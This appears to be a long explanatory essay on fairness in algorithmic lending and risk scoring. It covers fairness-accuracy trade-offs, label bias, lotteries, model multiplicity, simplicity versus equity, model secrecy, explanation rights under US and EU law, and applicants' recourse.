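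Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data about topics such as income and health insurance, to find out which kind of intervention gets closest to the frontier. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because researchers started from models of different quality and required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods some gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" each constrained model by resetting its cut-offs for accuracy alone, which revealed how good its underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its cut-offs for each group, allowing gaps of various sizes. This simple method matched or beat every other one at every level of fairness.

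Agarwal and colleagues had found that their game-based method generally matched or beat its rivals on four datasets. Post-processing almost eliminated the gaps but sometimes made more errors, while reweighting often left large gaps. Cruz and Hardt's result casts doubt on this finding because it suggests that much of post-processing's apparent disadvantage came from how researchers had compared the methods.

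Wilms and Heitz offer a theoretical reason why the choice of method should matter less than it seems. They prove that, for a wide range of criteria, the models on the frontier apply a separate cut-off in each group to people's probability of success. Engineers who get as far as the frontier end up with the same kind of rule, whether they changed the data, the training or the decisions. (The theorem concerns criteria that compare one average per group. Equalized odds compares two, so it can still require a lottery.)

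For some fairness criteria, the best rule has an upper cut-off as well as a lower one, so the lender rejects the applicants most likely to repay in favor of others who are less likely to. Suppose a lender must equalize precision, the share of approved borrowers who repay, and that share is higher in group A than in group B. The lender could comply by turning away group A's safest applicants. This rule would be mathematically optimal but hard to defend to the people it excluded.

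Post-processing also did well in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which compared methods on synthetic records generated with random noise to protect people's privacy. Methods that changed the data or the training were more sensitive to the noise. A practical drawback of post-processing is that the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

A lender whose model is below the fairness-accuracy frontier can make it fairer without losing accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which constrained training of mortgage models reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without making the models less accurate. The paper proposes a less demanding approach, in which lenders compare different types of model before fine-tuning any one of them, because types that are about equally accurate can differ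 in fairness.

### How large is the loss in practice?

The best-known evidence that the loss can be negligible comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that could help only some of the people who needed it:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most at risk of returning to jail.
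- San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to visit all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- A hypothetical scheme would advise 1,000 teachers whose appeals on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose were likely to fail.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by the list's precision and fairness by the true positive rate, which here is the share of people in need who made it onto the list. They ranked people within each group and chose a cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates matched and the list stayed the same length. To imitate real use, they set the cut-offs on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

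Before the adjustment, every programme had large gaps between groups. In Kansas, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The adjustment brought the ratio between groups close to one, and precision changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes, too little to distinguish from chance. A more elaborate method, picking the best model for each group separately, did no better overall. It did worse for the small Hispanic group in Kansas, probably because the researchers had too little data to pick that group's model reliably.

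*Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021), a report on the study, quotes Ghani's broad conclusion: "You actually can get both." The paper itself is more careful and suggests two conditions that may have kept the loss of accuracy small. Both are worth checking before applying the result elsewhere.

One condition that keeps the loss of accuracy small is a short list. A short list contains only people at high risk, and many of those just below the cut-off have nearly the same risk. Suppose the Kansas programme replaces 30 people who have a 50% chance of returning to jail with 30 who have a 45% chance. On average, the new list includes 1.5 fewer people who would return to jail, or 0.3% of the list. A lender that approves nearly half its applicants may have to make larger changes to close a gap of the same size. The other condition is that the model predicts about equally well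 for each group. If it predicts badly for one group, the operator has to go further down that group's ranking to find enough people in need, and wrongly selects more people as a result.

The lender in the example fails the second condition. The fairness criterion is also different, since the lender's true positive rates already match and the lottery equalizes false positive rates. So the lender's three-point loss is compatible with what Rodolfa and colleagues found.

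Than points out that a small overall loss in accuracy can also hide a large one within a small group. If group B made up 5% of the lender's applicants instead of half, the lottery would still reduce accuracy within the group by six points, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points. Rodolfa and colleagues tested whether group size affected their results by varying the Hispanic share of the Kansas data from 5% to 38%, and their conclusion held.

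### Accurate about what?

All these figures rest on the assumption that the labels are correct. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Cofone (2025) argues that this assumption makes the trade-off look more general than it is. An employer wants to know who will be a good employee, but its model may instead predict who resembles the current staff. If resemblance is a biased measure, a fairness constraint can make the model better at finding good employees even though it becomes worse at predicting resemblance. Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off, only choices about what to measure and whose interests to put first, though a trade-off may still arise in particular cases.

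The lending example shows how this can happen. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a debt collector failed to record a third of group B's repayments. The records suggest that 400 of its members would repay, but 600 would. To equalize approval rates, the lender approves 180 more people in the group. According to the records, 70 of them would repay and 110 would default. In fact, 140 would repay and 40 would default.

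| Effect of approving 180 more people in group B | By the records | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 70 | 140 |
| Bad loans added | 110 | 40 |
| Change in correct decisions | −40 | +100 |

An engineer who tested the new model against the records would report that the fairness rule had reduced accuracy, even though the lender had judged 100 more people correctly because of it.

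This is a strong objection to any general law that fairness reduces accuracy. Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that criteria such as equalized odds can't conflict with accuracy because they are themselves about error rates. The lottery is a counterexample, because it equalized the error rates by adding errors, and the lender would have lost accuracy even if every label had been correct.

Bad labels can also make fairness methods fail. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated lending decisions with various kinds of bias in the data. As errors in the recorded outcomes increased, accuracy fell steadily because the model couldn't detect them. Most post-processing methods also failed to meet any group fairness criterion. A lottery tuned to faulty records equalizes the recorded error rates but can leave the real ones unequal. Demographic parity avoids this problem because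 it ignores outcomes, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a group whose repayments went unrecorded from one whose members actually defaulted.

A lender can't tell from its records alone which of these it is dealing with, and the records contain no outcomes for people it refused. It could start by checking the bank statements of a sample of borrowers marked as defaulters for unrecorded payments.

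## Does enforcing fairness make a system harder to answer for?

A lender that corrects for group totals will refuse some people for reasons that have nothing to do with them. This doesn't necessarily make it less accountable, because lenders already make and defend such decisions. If a bank's own borrowing costs rise and it raises its cut-off from 80% to 82%, an applicant who scores 81% is refused because of those costs. The bank can still answer for the decision by stating the rule, showing that it applied the rule to everyone, and defending it before a regulator.

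Cases are harder when a correction takes away one of these abilities through chance, arbitrary choices in training, separate rules for different groups, or complexity. Some of these problems come only from particular methods, so an operator can avoid them by choosing another. A conflict that no method can avoid would be more serious.

### Losing a draw

In the running example, the lender equalized its error rates by deciding one in seven of group B's applications by lottery. As a result, it rejected about eleven people whom the model would have approved, and about nine of them would have repaid.

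The lender can truthfully tell applicants who lost the draw that their applications were good enough and that they were unlucky. It can also publish the odds and let an auditor check that nobody rigged the draw. But the applicants have nothing to correct. If one of them finds a mistake in her credit file, fixing it won't help her, because the file played no part in the refusal.

One substitute is a fixed rule that imitates the lottery. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies procedures that turn a randomized model into a deterministic one while roughly preserving its outputs. For example, the lender could calculate a number from the digits in each application and refuse people whose number falls in a certain range. The same application would always get the same answer, which makes the decision easier to check. But an applicant refused because of the digits in her postcode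 is given no better reason than one who lost a draw. She may be worse off, because the refusal looks like a judgment about her.

A fixed rule that uses only meaningful features can be less accurate than a randomized one. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only fixed rules with equal approval rates across groups are to approve everyone or no one. Either is wrong half the time, while a randomized rule is wrong three-eighths of the time. A lender with two equally large groups could face the same numbers. Suppose half of group A have steady jobs and a 75% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 25% chance. Half of group B would repay, but the lender can't tell which half. Its best fair rule is to approve the people in A with steady jobs and toss a coin for each person in B.

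The lender in the running example has an easier solution, because it knows which eleven people were refused loans because of the lottery. If it let them appeal and approved them all, the true positive rate in group B would be about 82% instead of 80%, and the false positive rate would be 20.3% instead of 20%. A lender that accepts a two-point gap can reverse all eleven refusals. The conflict comes from requiring exact equality and using a lottery to achieve it.

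Some philosophers would defend the lottery itself. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on John Broome's theory that fairness is about satisfying people's claims. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it straight to one overrides the other's claim, whereas a draw gives both a chance. Broome thinks a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have a chance too, so he favours a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. But a patient with a 1% chance of survival might then beat one with a 99% chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws for the rest among people near the cut-off.

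One test of lotteries used Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places reduced the share that went to such people by only 0.8%. Lotteries also help when many employers buy the same software and all reject the same candidates. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up 2% of the expected benefit reduced the number of people everyone rejected by more than 20%.

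The lender's lottery fits this theory better than one might expect, at least within group B. Applicants whom the model would approve are much more likely to get a loan than those it would refuse, but even the latter have a chance. In group A, though, the people whom the model refuses never get a ticket. Nor is the lender short of loans. It holds the draw only to equalize error rates. A training programme with 100 places and 150 equally needy applicants has a much better case. (Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice altogether, because defendants are not competing with one another and each is entitled to a separate judgment.)

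Any operator that decides cases by lottery should expect to defend it. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public what should happen when two equally good models disagree about a person. Choosing at random was the least popular answer, and respondents preferred to leave the decision to a human expert.

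### When equally good models disagree

Disagreements like this are common. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the computer's supposedly random steps. A model trained with a different seed may be just as accurate but approve different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates that, in the COMPAS data, equally good models can give conflicting predictions for 44% of people if the models are linear and 69% if they are decision trees.

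A lender can give an applicant the reasons its model used even when another, equally good model would have reached the opposite decision. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) adds that people with such unstable decisions may also get unreliable explanations and unreliable advice about how to change the result.

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fairness constraint can leave engineers with more equally good models to choose from, even though it rules some models out. In the paper's simplest example, the model is a single cut-off, and one cut-off is more accurate than all the others. That cut-off breaks the fairness limit, so the engineers have to move it up or down. This leaves two best cut-offs, one higher and one lower, which are equally accurate and equally fair. The decision for anyone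 who falls between them depends on which one the engineers happen to pick.

Equal accuracy across groups also puts no useful limit on how much models can disagree about individuals. Suppose each of several models is wrong about 17% of the people in every group. If their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, six models would be enough for everyone to receive conflicting decisions.

That is a worst case, so Long and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten versions of each of three common types of model, changing only the seed, then applied several fairness methods. Their data covered American high-school students, Brazilian college entrance exams and American incomes. By the usual measures, the corrections worked very well on the Brazilian data. The average gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two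 of the methods, about half the people's scores varied much more between versions than before, while the other half's became steadier. When predicting students' performance, the corrected models gave consistent predictions for about half the students, but for 20% of students the prediction was comparable to a coin toss. A looser fairness constraint produced about as much instability as a strict one.

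The choice of method matters a good deal. With one of the methods that Long and colleagues tested, the versions agreed about 90% of people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared corrections that were about equally fair and accurate on five datasets. Of all the people whose decision at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had it changed by every method. They also ran each method ten times:

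| Method, on American census data | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues' game between learner and auditor | 18.9% | 0.06% |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reversing the model's least confident decisions | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Almost nobody had their decision changed by the game every time, whereas the last method always changed the same people's decisions. Yet that method was one of the two that increased instability in Long and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because Krco and colleagues corrected one fixed model, while Long and colleagues retrained the underlying model each time. A stable correction doesn't help an applicant much if the underlying model changes with every retraining.

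Long and colleagues' remedy is to train many corrected models and average their scores. They prove that the chance of two such averages differing by any given amount shrinks exponentially as the number of models, m, grows. With equal weights, the chance that two averages differ by at least ν for a particular person is at most

4 × e^(−ν²m/2)

This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of models. The lender would need nearly 900 to keep the chance of a 10-point difference below 5%. In the experiments, however, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the high-school data reduced instability to its level before the correction. The averaged models also stayed fair, although Long and colleagues can't prove that they always will.

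Averaging the scores of several models makes the result more stable, but it doesn't make it right. If half the models would approve an applicant and half would refuse her, the average hides how close the decision was. Meyer and colleagues warn that hiding this makes an algorithm harder to challenge. A lender could avoid the problem by keeping the individual scores and telling the applicant that the models disagreed.

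### Do the gaps survive a better measurement?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, suggest that many corrections may be unnecessary in the first place. They trained 101 models, each on a different random resample of the same training data, and measured how often two of the models agreed about each person. They call this self-consistency. If B₀ of the B models refuse somebody and B₁ approve,

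self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. On the COMPAS data, one common type of model had a self-consistency below 0.7 for about half the people, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was in effect a coin toss.

Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote, but made no prediction if self-consistency was below 0.75, so at least 87 of 101 models had to agree. In a second version, each voter was itself an average of many models, which led to fewer abstentions. In almost every dataset they tried, error rates on the remaining predictions were close to equal between groups, without any fairness correction. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 1.8 to 3 percentage points.

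Abstaining improved fairness less than this result suggests. The average gap among the single COMPAS models was already small, at 2.1 points. But the gap varied greatly from model to model, so researchers who tested only a few could easily report a large disparity that another training run would have removed. In a set of 244,107 mortgage records from New York, abstaining when the models disagreed cut the rate of missed positives from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else, but the gap between the groups rose slightly, from 0.7 to 1.1 points. An older census dataset was an exception to the general finding, because the gap between men and women started at 6.3 points and was still 4.1 after the unstable cases were removed.

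These results also do not refute ProPublica's charge against COMPAS, because Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the data, whereas ProPublica examined the scores the county used.

Someone also has to decide the cases on which the models abstain, which can be almost half of the cases in COMPAS. These are the hard cases, and in the older census data the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people they abstained on, compared with 8% of the others. If a loan officer decides these cases, the gap between groups may reappear in the officer's decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity has mostly not tested whether disagreement among models carries through to the decisions people make with them.

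Arbitrariness, then, is a problem for accountability with or without a fairness rule. Some corrections make it worse, and averaging removes much of the damage. A sensible lender would average first, then correct only any gap that remains. It should also set its design and evaluation choices in advance and disclose how many models it tried. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) notes that different choices can give one model very different fairness scores, so an operator can "hack" the measure.

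Fairness can also give a lender a reason for choosing one model over others that are equally accurate. If it has a hundred such models, choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups is easier to justify than choosing the one the computer produced first. Dai and colleagues find that deliberately searching among about equally accurate models yields a much fairer model than picking one at random.

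### Separate rules for separate groups

The surcharge in the previous section led to cut-offs of 60% for group A and 40% for group B. Separate cut-offs are about the easiest fairness correction to explain. The lender can tell a refused applicant from group A that her estimated chance of repaying was 55%, that it required 60% from her group, and that it would have approved her if she had been in group B.

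That explanation is also strong evidence for a claim of disparate treatment. Answering such a claim in court is part of being accountable, but the lender could become less accountable if it tries to avoid the claim by having the same adjustment trained into other features. It will then cite an applicant's job or address in its stated reasons without explaining why those features carry the weights they do.

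Krco and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fairness corrections can make a model rely on hidden criteria to satisfy the constraint. Suppose a lender must approve more women without looking at sex. Its model might favour people who have worked part-time. Men who worked part-time would benefit, and women who had always worked full-time would lose out, for a reason that has no bearing on whether they repay. Both groups could reasonably ask for an explanation, and the lender would be embarrassed to admit that the model favoured part-time work to get more women approved.

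A lender can sometimes reduce the gap without separate rules, by collecting better evidence about applicants or choosing a fairer model among equally accurate ones. If that isn't enough, it faces a conflict. Wilms and Heitz proved that the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy often use separate cut-offs. Where the law forbids those, a lender that refuses to disguise them has to accept a larger gap or a less accurate model. But this conflict is between a fairness criterion and a legal rule, which a legislature could change. Separate cut-offs are still easier to answer for when they are stated openly than when they are disguised.

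### Do fairer rules have to be more complicated?

Only one of the arguments for a conflict rests on a theorem. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) consider rules that are simple because they ignore some differences between applicants, as when a college stops reading admission essays. Such a rule sorts people into cells by the features it does use and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score.

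They assume that an applicant's true merit depends on their features and not on their group, and that the disadvantaged group's share of applicants shrinks steadily as merit rises. Merit means whatever the decision-maker is looking for, such as the chance of repaying a loan. They then prove that for every simple rule there is another rule that does at least as well on both the average merit of the people selected and the share of them from the disadvantaged group, however many people are selected. For some numbers of people selected, the other rule does strictly better on both.

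An invented case shows how. A lender looks only at whether applicants have steady jobs, and 100 of them do.

| Applicants with steady jobs | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 60 | 10 | 95% |
| Without savings | 20 | 10 | 65% |

The lender can make 50 loans. Three of its options are these.

| Who gets the loans | Share who repay | Share from disadvantaged group |
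|---|---|---|
| 50 of the 100, at random | 86% | 20% |
| The ten disadvantaged savers, then 40 others at random | 87% | 29% |
| 50 of the 70 savers, at random | 95% | 14% |

The top row shows the simple rule. Separating the ten disadvantaged savers from the rest of the cell and approving them first improves both figures. The proof works by showing that a step of this kind is always possible.

But the improvement requires the lender to know who belongs to which group. If it uses savings but ignores group, as in the bottom row, more borrowers repay but fewer come from the disadvantaged group. In this example, no rule based on jobs and savings alone improves both figures. So the theorem doesn't show that adding detail makes a model fairer. Much of the improvement comes from treating two people with the same savings differently, which again raises the problem of disparate treatment. Kleinberg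 and Mullainathan reply that the groups needn't be legally protected ones, and that institutions already consider things like growing up in a poor area.

The improved rule also isn't hard to understand, since it fits in one line of a table. The theorem sets no minimum size for the improvement, so a simple rule might sacrifice very little. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simplifying a model is only one way to make it interpretable, and they show that the result can fail if the disadvantaged group merely has lower merit on average. Under the theorem's assumptions, the conflict between simplicity and equity is unavoidable, but a lender can give up some simplicity and still explain its decisions.

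Their second theorem, which concerns decision-makers who leave information out, is more troubling for people who want simple rules. In the lending case, a lender who knew about savings would have no financial reason to consider anyone's group, but a lender who ignores savings does. Among people with steady jobs, 87.5% of the advantaged group would repay and 80% of the disadvantaged group would, so a lender interested only in repayment gains by favouring the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any simplification of this kind that ignores group creates the same incentive.

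They connect the result to American laws that stop employers asking job applicants about criminal records. Agan and Starr found in a large field experiment that racial disparities in callbacks rose after such laws took effect. Employers who couldn't see a record may have used race to guess at it. A rule that ignores savings also wrongs the disadvantaged saver regardless of how others are treated, because she has evidence that she would repay and the lender won't look at it. In her case, a slightly more complicated rule would be fairer and easier to justify.

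### Complicated or secret?

Models can also be hard to answer for because their owners keep them secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that the long dispute about whether COMPAS was fair distracted people from the more basic wrong of secrecy. COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information, mostly from a questionnaire, and its maker doesn't disclose the calculation. If clerks entered 1% of the answers wrongly, about three in four forms would contain a mistake.

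A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found the mistake on his form only afterwards, and he couldn't show that it had affected the score because he didn't have the formula. Nobody had applied a fairness correction to his case. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) likewise says that secret scores make inputs hard to check and may violate defendants' right to due process.

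Secrecy also hampered the argument about fairness. ProPublica used a statistical model to test whether race affected the scores after accounting for age and criminal history, and assumed that the effect of age was a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted the lowest scores at each age and found a curve, which contradicts COMPAS's documentation and undermines that part of ProPublica's analysis. It doesn't change the error rates that ProPublica counted. Rudin and colleagues can't confirm their reconstruction because only the maker knows the formula.

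They contrast this with a model that anybody can check, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. Its false positive rate is about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because the Black defendants in Broward County were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. People may still disagree about whether using age is fair, but they can see where the gap comes from, and a defendant can check the prediction against his date of birth.

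Rudin and colleagues cite studies on several datasets, including Broward County's, in which models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. This is good evidence that courts don't need secret models. It is weaker evidence against Kleinberg and Mullainathan, because matching a complicated model's accuracy doesn't show that a simple model selects as many people from a disadvantaged group as it could. The evidence also comes from criminal justice, where a few facts about a person provide most of the useful information. A lender with years of bank transactions might lose more accuracy by simplifying its model.

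The usual defence of secrecy is that companies won't invest in models that rivals can copy. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics are willing to build risk models for courts for free. Few academics would do the same for a commercial lender. But a lender can keep its model from competitors and still show it to a regulator and give each applicant the inputs and calculation behind their score, information Rodríguez lacked.

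Buying a model whose workings are secret and correcting its output is a poor way to get both fairness and accountability. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines such corrections in vendor-controlled systems that warn universities about students at risk of failing. It concludes that the corrections can't replace structural reform, even when they improve several fairness measures at once. It could not establish whether a difference between international students and others came from the algorithm, admissions or the support students received. A university using such a system can make the results more even across groups, but it still can't tell a student why the system flagged her.

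## Can a person refused by a model learn why and have the decision corrected?

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula simple enough to check by hand:

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands of dollars − 3 × missed payments

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 2 points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender turns her down. To overturn the refusal, she has to learn the reason for it, find out whether it was based on a mistake, and persuade someone to review it.

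### What an American lender has to tell her

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected credit applicant to reasons. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the details. The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give its specific reasons in writing or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must name the main factors that counted against her, not just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender must name a factor even if she can't see what it has to do with repayment, and the official comments give "age of automobile" as an example.

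But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "income" without adding that $40,000 would have been enough. It also has some choice about which factor to put first. The comments let it pick the factor on which she fell furthest below the average, and the average can be that of people who barely passed or that of all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give different answers:

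| | Points for income | Points for missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 6 | −3 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 6.8 | −1.8 |
| Average of all applicants | 10 | −1.5 |

She lost the most points on missed payments when compared with people who barely passed (1.2, against 0.8 for income), but on income when compared with everyone (4, against 1.5 for missed payments).

Some lenders may not manage even this much. In 2025, Earnest Operations, a student lender, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation in Massachusetts, while denying the allegations. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who turned down an applicant had to choose the reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu at times lacked factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, so employees chose another reason.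 Later, Earnest used software to generate the reasons. When the software produced none, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application, without any insight into the model.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on a checklist of sample reasons if the real reason wasn't on it. In May 2025 it withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which was about refusals based on complex algorithms. The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, which covers credit scoring systems with or without the circular.

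### The European right to an explanation

European applicants rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

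These rights had a gap when one company produced the score and another used it, an example of the problem of "many hands." SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bad report on a woman known in court as OQ, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the actual decisions, but those customers generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

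In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A scoring agency in that position must therefore meet the conditions of Article 22 and answer the applicant's questions itself.

In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her by automated means as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score suggesting that her credit was very good and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this account was false.

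In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation, because she couldn't contest a decision whose reasons she didn't understand. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she could follow. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

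The agency also couldn't withhold information just by invoking trade secrecy. It had to hand the material it considered secret to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh its interests against hers and decide how much she could see. An Austrian law that generally put trade secrets first was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, sees practical difficulties because most data protection authorities have no power to decide what counts as a trade secret, and it is unclear how much of a trade secret a company has to hand over.

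CK's rights are stronger on paper than an American applicant's, but enforcing them has been slow. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019. The agency told her nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and more than five years later judges were still deciding what the agency had to tell her. An American lender's duty to explain a refusal is vaguer, but it has a 30-day deadline.

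### What would have to change

The explanation the Court suggested resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have produced a different decision. For the refused applicant, it might be "with an income of $40,000, you would have got the loan", since 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. Wachter and her co-authors wanted such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time.

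The explanations do some of these jobs better than others. If the lender has her income wrong, the explanation shows her which figure to check. If the missed payment is a clerical error, her case is even stronger, because deleting it raises her score to 6. But she may object to the formula itself, in which one missed payment counts as much as $15,000 of income. She can't judge whether that penalty is justified just from knowing that $40,000 would have been enough.

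An explanation can also be true and useless, such as "you would have got the loan if you were ten years older". Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore ask whether a person can change the decision by changing things within her control, which they call recourse. If x is her data, a is a set of changes and A(x) contains the changes open to her, their software solves this problem:

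minimise cost(a; x), subject to: the model approves x + a, and a is in A(x)

She can earn more but can't undo a missed payment, so she would need a raise of $10,000. The software can also list several ways to succeed. If no permitted change works, it proves that she has no recourse. Even a completely transparent model can leave people with little or no recourse. With three missed payments, for example, she would need an income of $70,000.

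Small choices by engineers can take away people's recourse. In data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a setting that limits how many features a model uses. Accuracy barely changed, but under some settings part of the population had no recourse. For the median person who still had it, the smallest change that would reverse a refusal grew from 20 percentile places in some feature to 39. People lost recourse because one feature recorded whether they had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with a feature for recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop affecting the decision.

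The lists can also show that a model behaves strangely. One list that Ustun and colleagues produced for a 28-year-old included increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. No lender would give that advice, but an applicant who saw it would have good grounds to question the model.

Lenders have reason to disclose less, because competitors might reconstruct a model from enough of these lists, as Ustun and colleagues acknowledge. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies decision-makers who strategically reveal only some of the profiles they would accept, so that some applicants make bigger changes than they need to. In its experiments, the extra effort often differed between groups.

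### The same score can demand more of one group

The following three applicants each score 3, two points short. Suppose the lender ignores missed payments once they are two years old.

| Income | Missed payments | Income needed | Raise needed | Can she wait instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | $25,000 | 67% | No |
| $30,000 | 1 | $40,000 | 33% | Yes |
| $45,000 | 2 | $55,000 | 22% | Yes |

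The applicant with the spotless record needs the largest raise relative to her income, and she is the only one who can't pass by waiting. If members of group B tend to earn less, more of their refused applicants will be in her position, even though the formula doesn't include group membership. Ustun and colleagues found differences of this kind between men and women with similar predicted risk in a German credit dataset, under a model that didn't use gender.

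Gaps in the training data can have the same effect. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, and set both to approve a tenth of applicants. To be approved, the median young adult had to move at least 14 percentiles in some feature under the first model and 66 under the second.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* that the average cost per refused applicant leaves out how many people the lender refuses. The lender in the running example refuses 44% of group A and 62% of group B. If every refused applicant needed a $10,000 raise, the cost per refusal would be equal, but the average over all applicants would be $4,400 in group A and $6,200 in group B. Barrainkua and colleagues also single out the burden on people who deserved approval. That burden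 would be equal here, at $2,000 per creditworthy applicant, because the lender wrongly refuses 20% of them in both groups.

The same instruction can also be harder for some people to follow than for others. A parent who can't work longer hours may have no way to earn another $10,000. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) simulated such personal limits on partly synthetic loan data and found that they can create disparities between groups, especially when the limits are correlated with race or gender.

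Making a model's decisions fairer doesn't reliably even out how much refused people in different groups must change to be approved. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) used five datasets, most of them about credit, to generate 3,357 counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have led a model to approve someone it had refused. Reweighting the training records generally brought the groups' approval rates closer together. But disadvantaged groups already had to make slightly larger changes than others, and reweighting increased the average gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance between two people.

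This is direct evidence that a fairness correction can make a refusal harder to overcome for the people it is meant to help, though the effect is small. Cavus and Yardimci recommend another method, which duplicates or removes records of people near the cut-off. I find that advice less convincing because the improvements they report are on measures where the methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On American income data, the method also overcorrected, making women who really had high incomes 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as equally qualified men to get a favourable prediction.

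The software that writes the explanations also affected the disparity. One program looked for the most similar person whom the model had approved, and its explanations required more of disadvantaged groups. Another searched all possible combinations of features and left almost no gap between groups. A lender can therefore reduce part of the disparity without changing its model.

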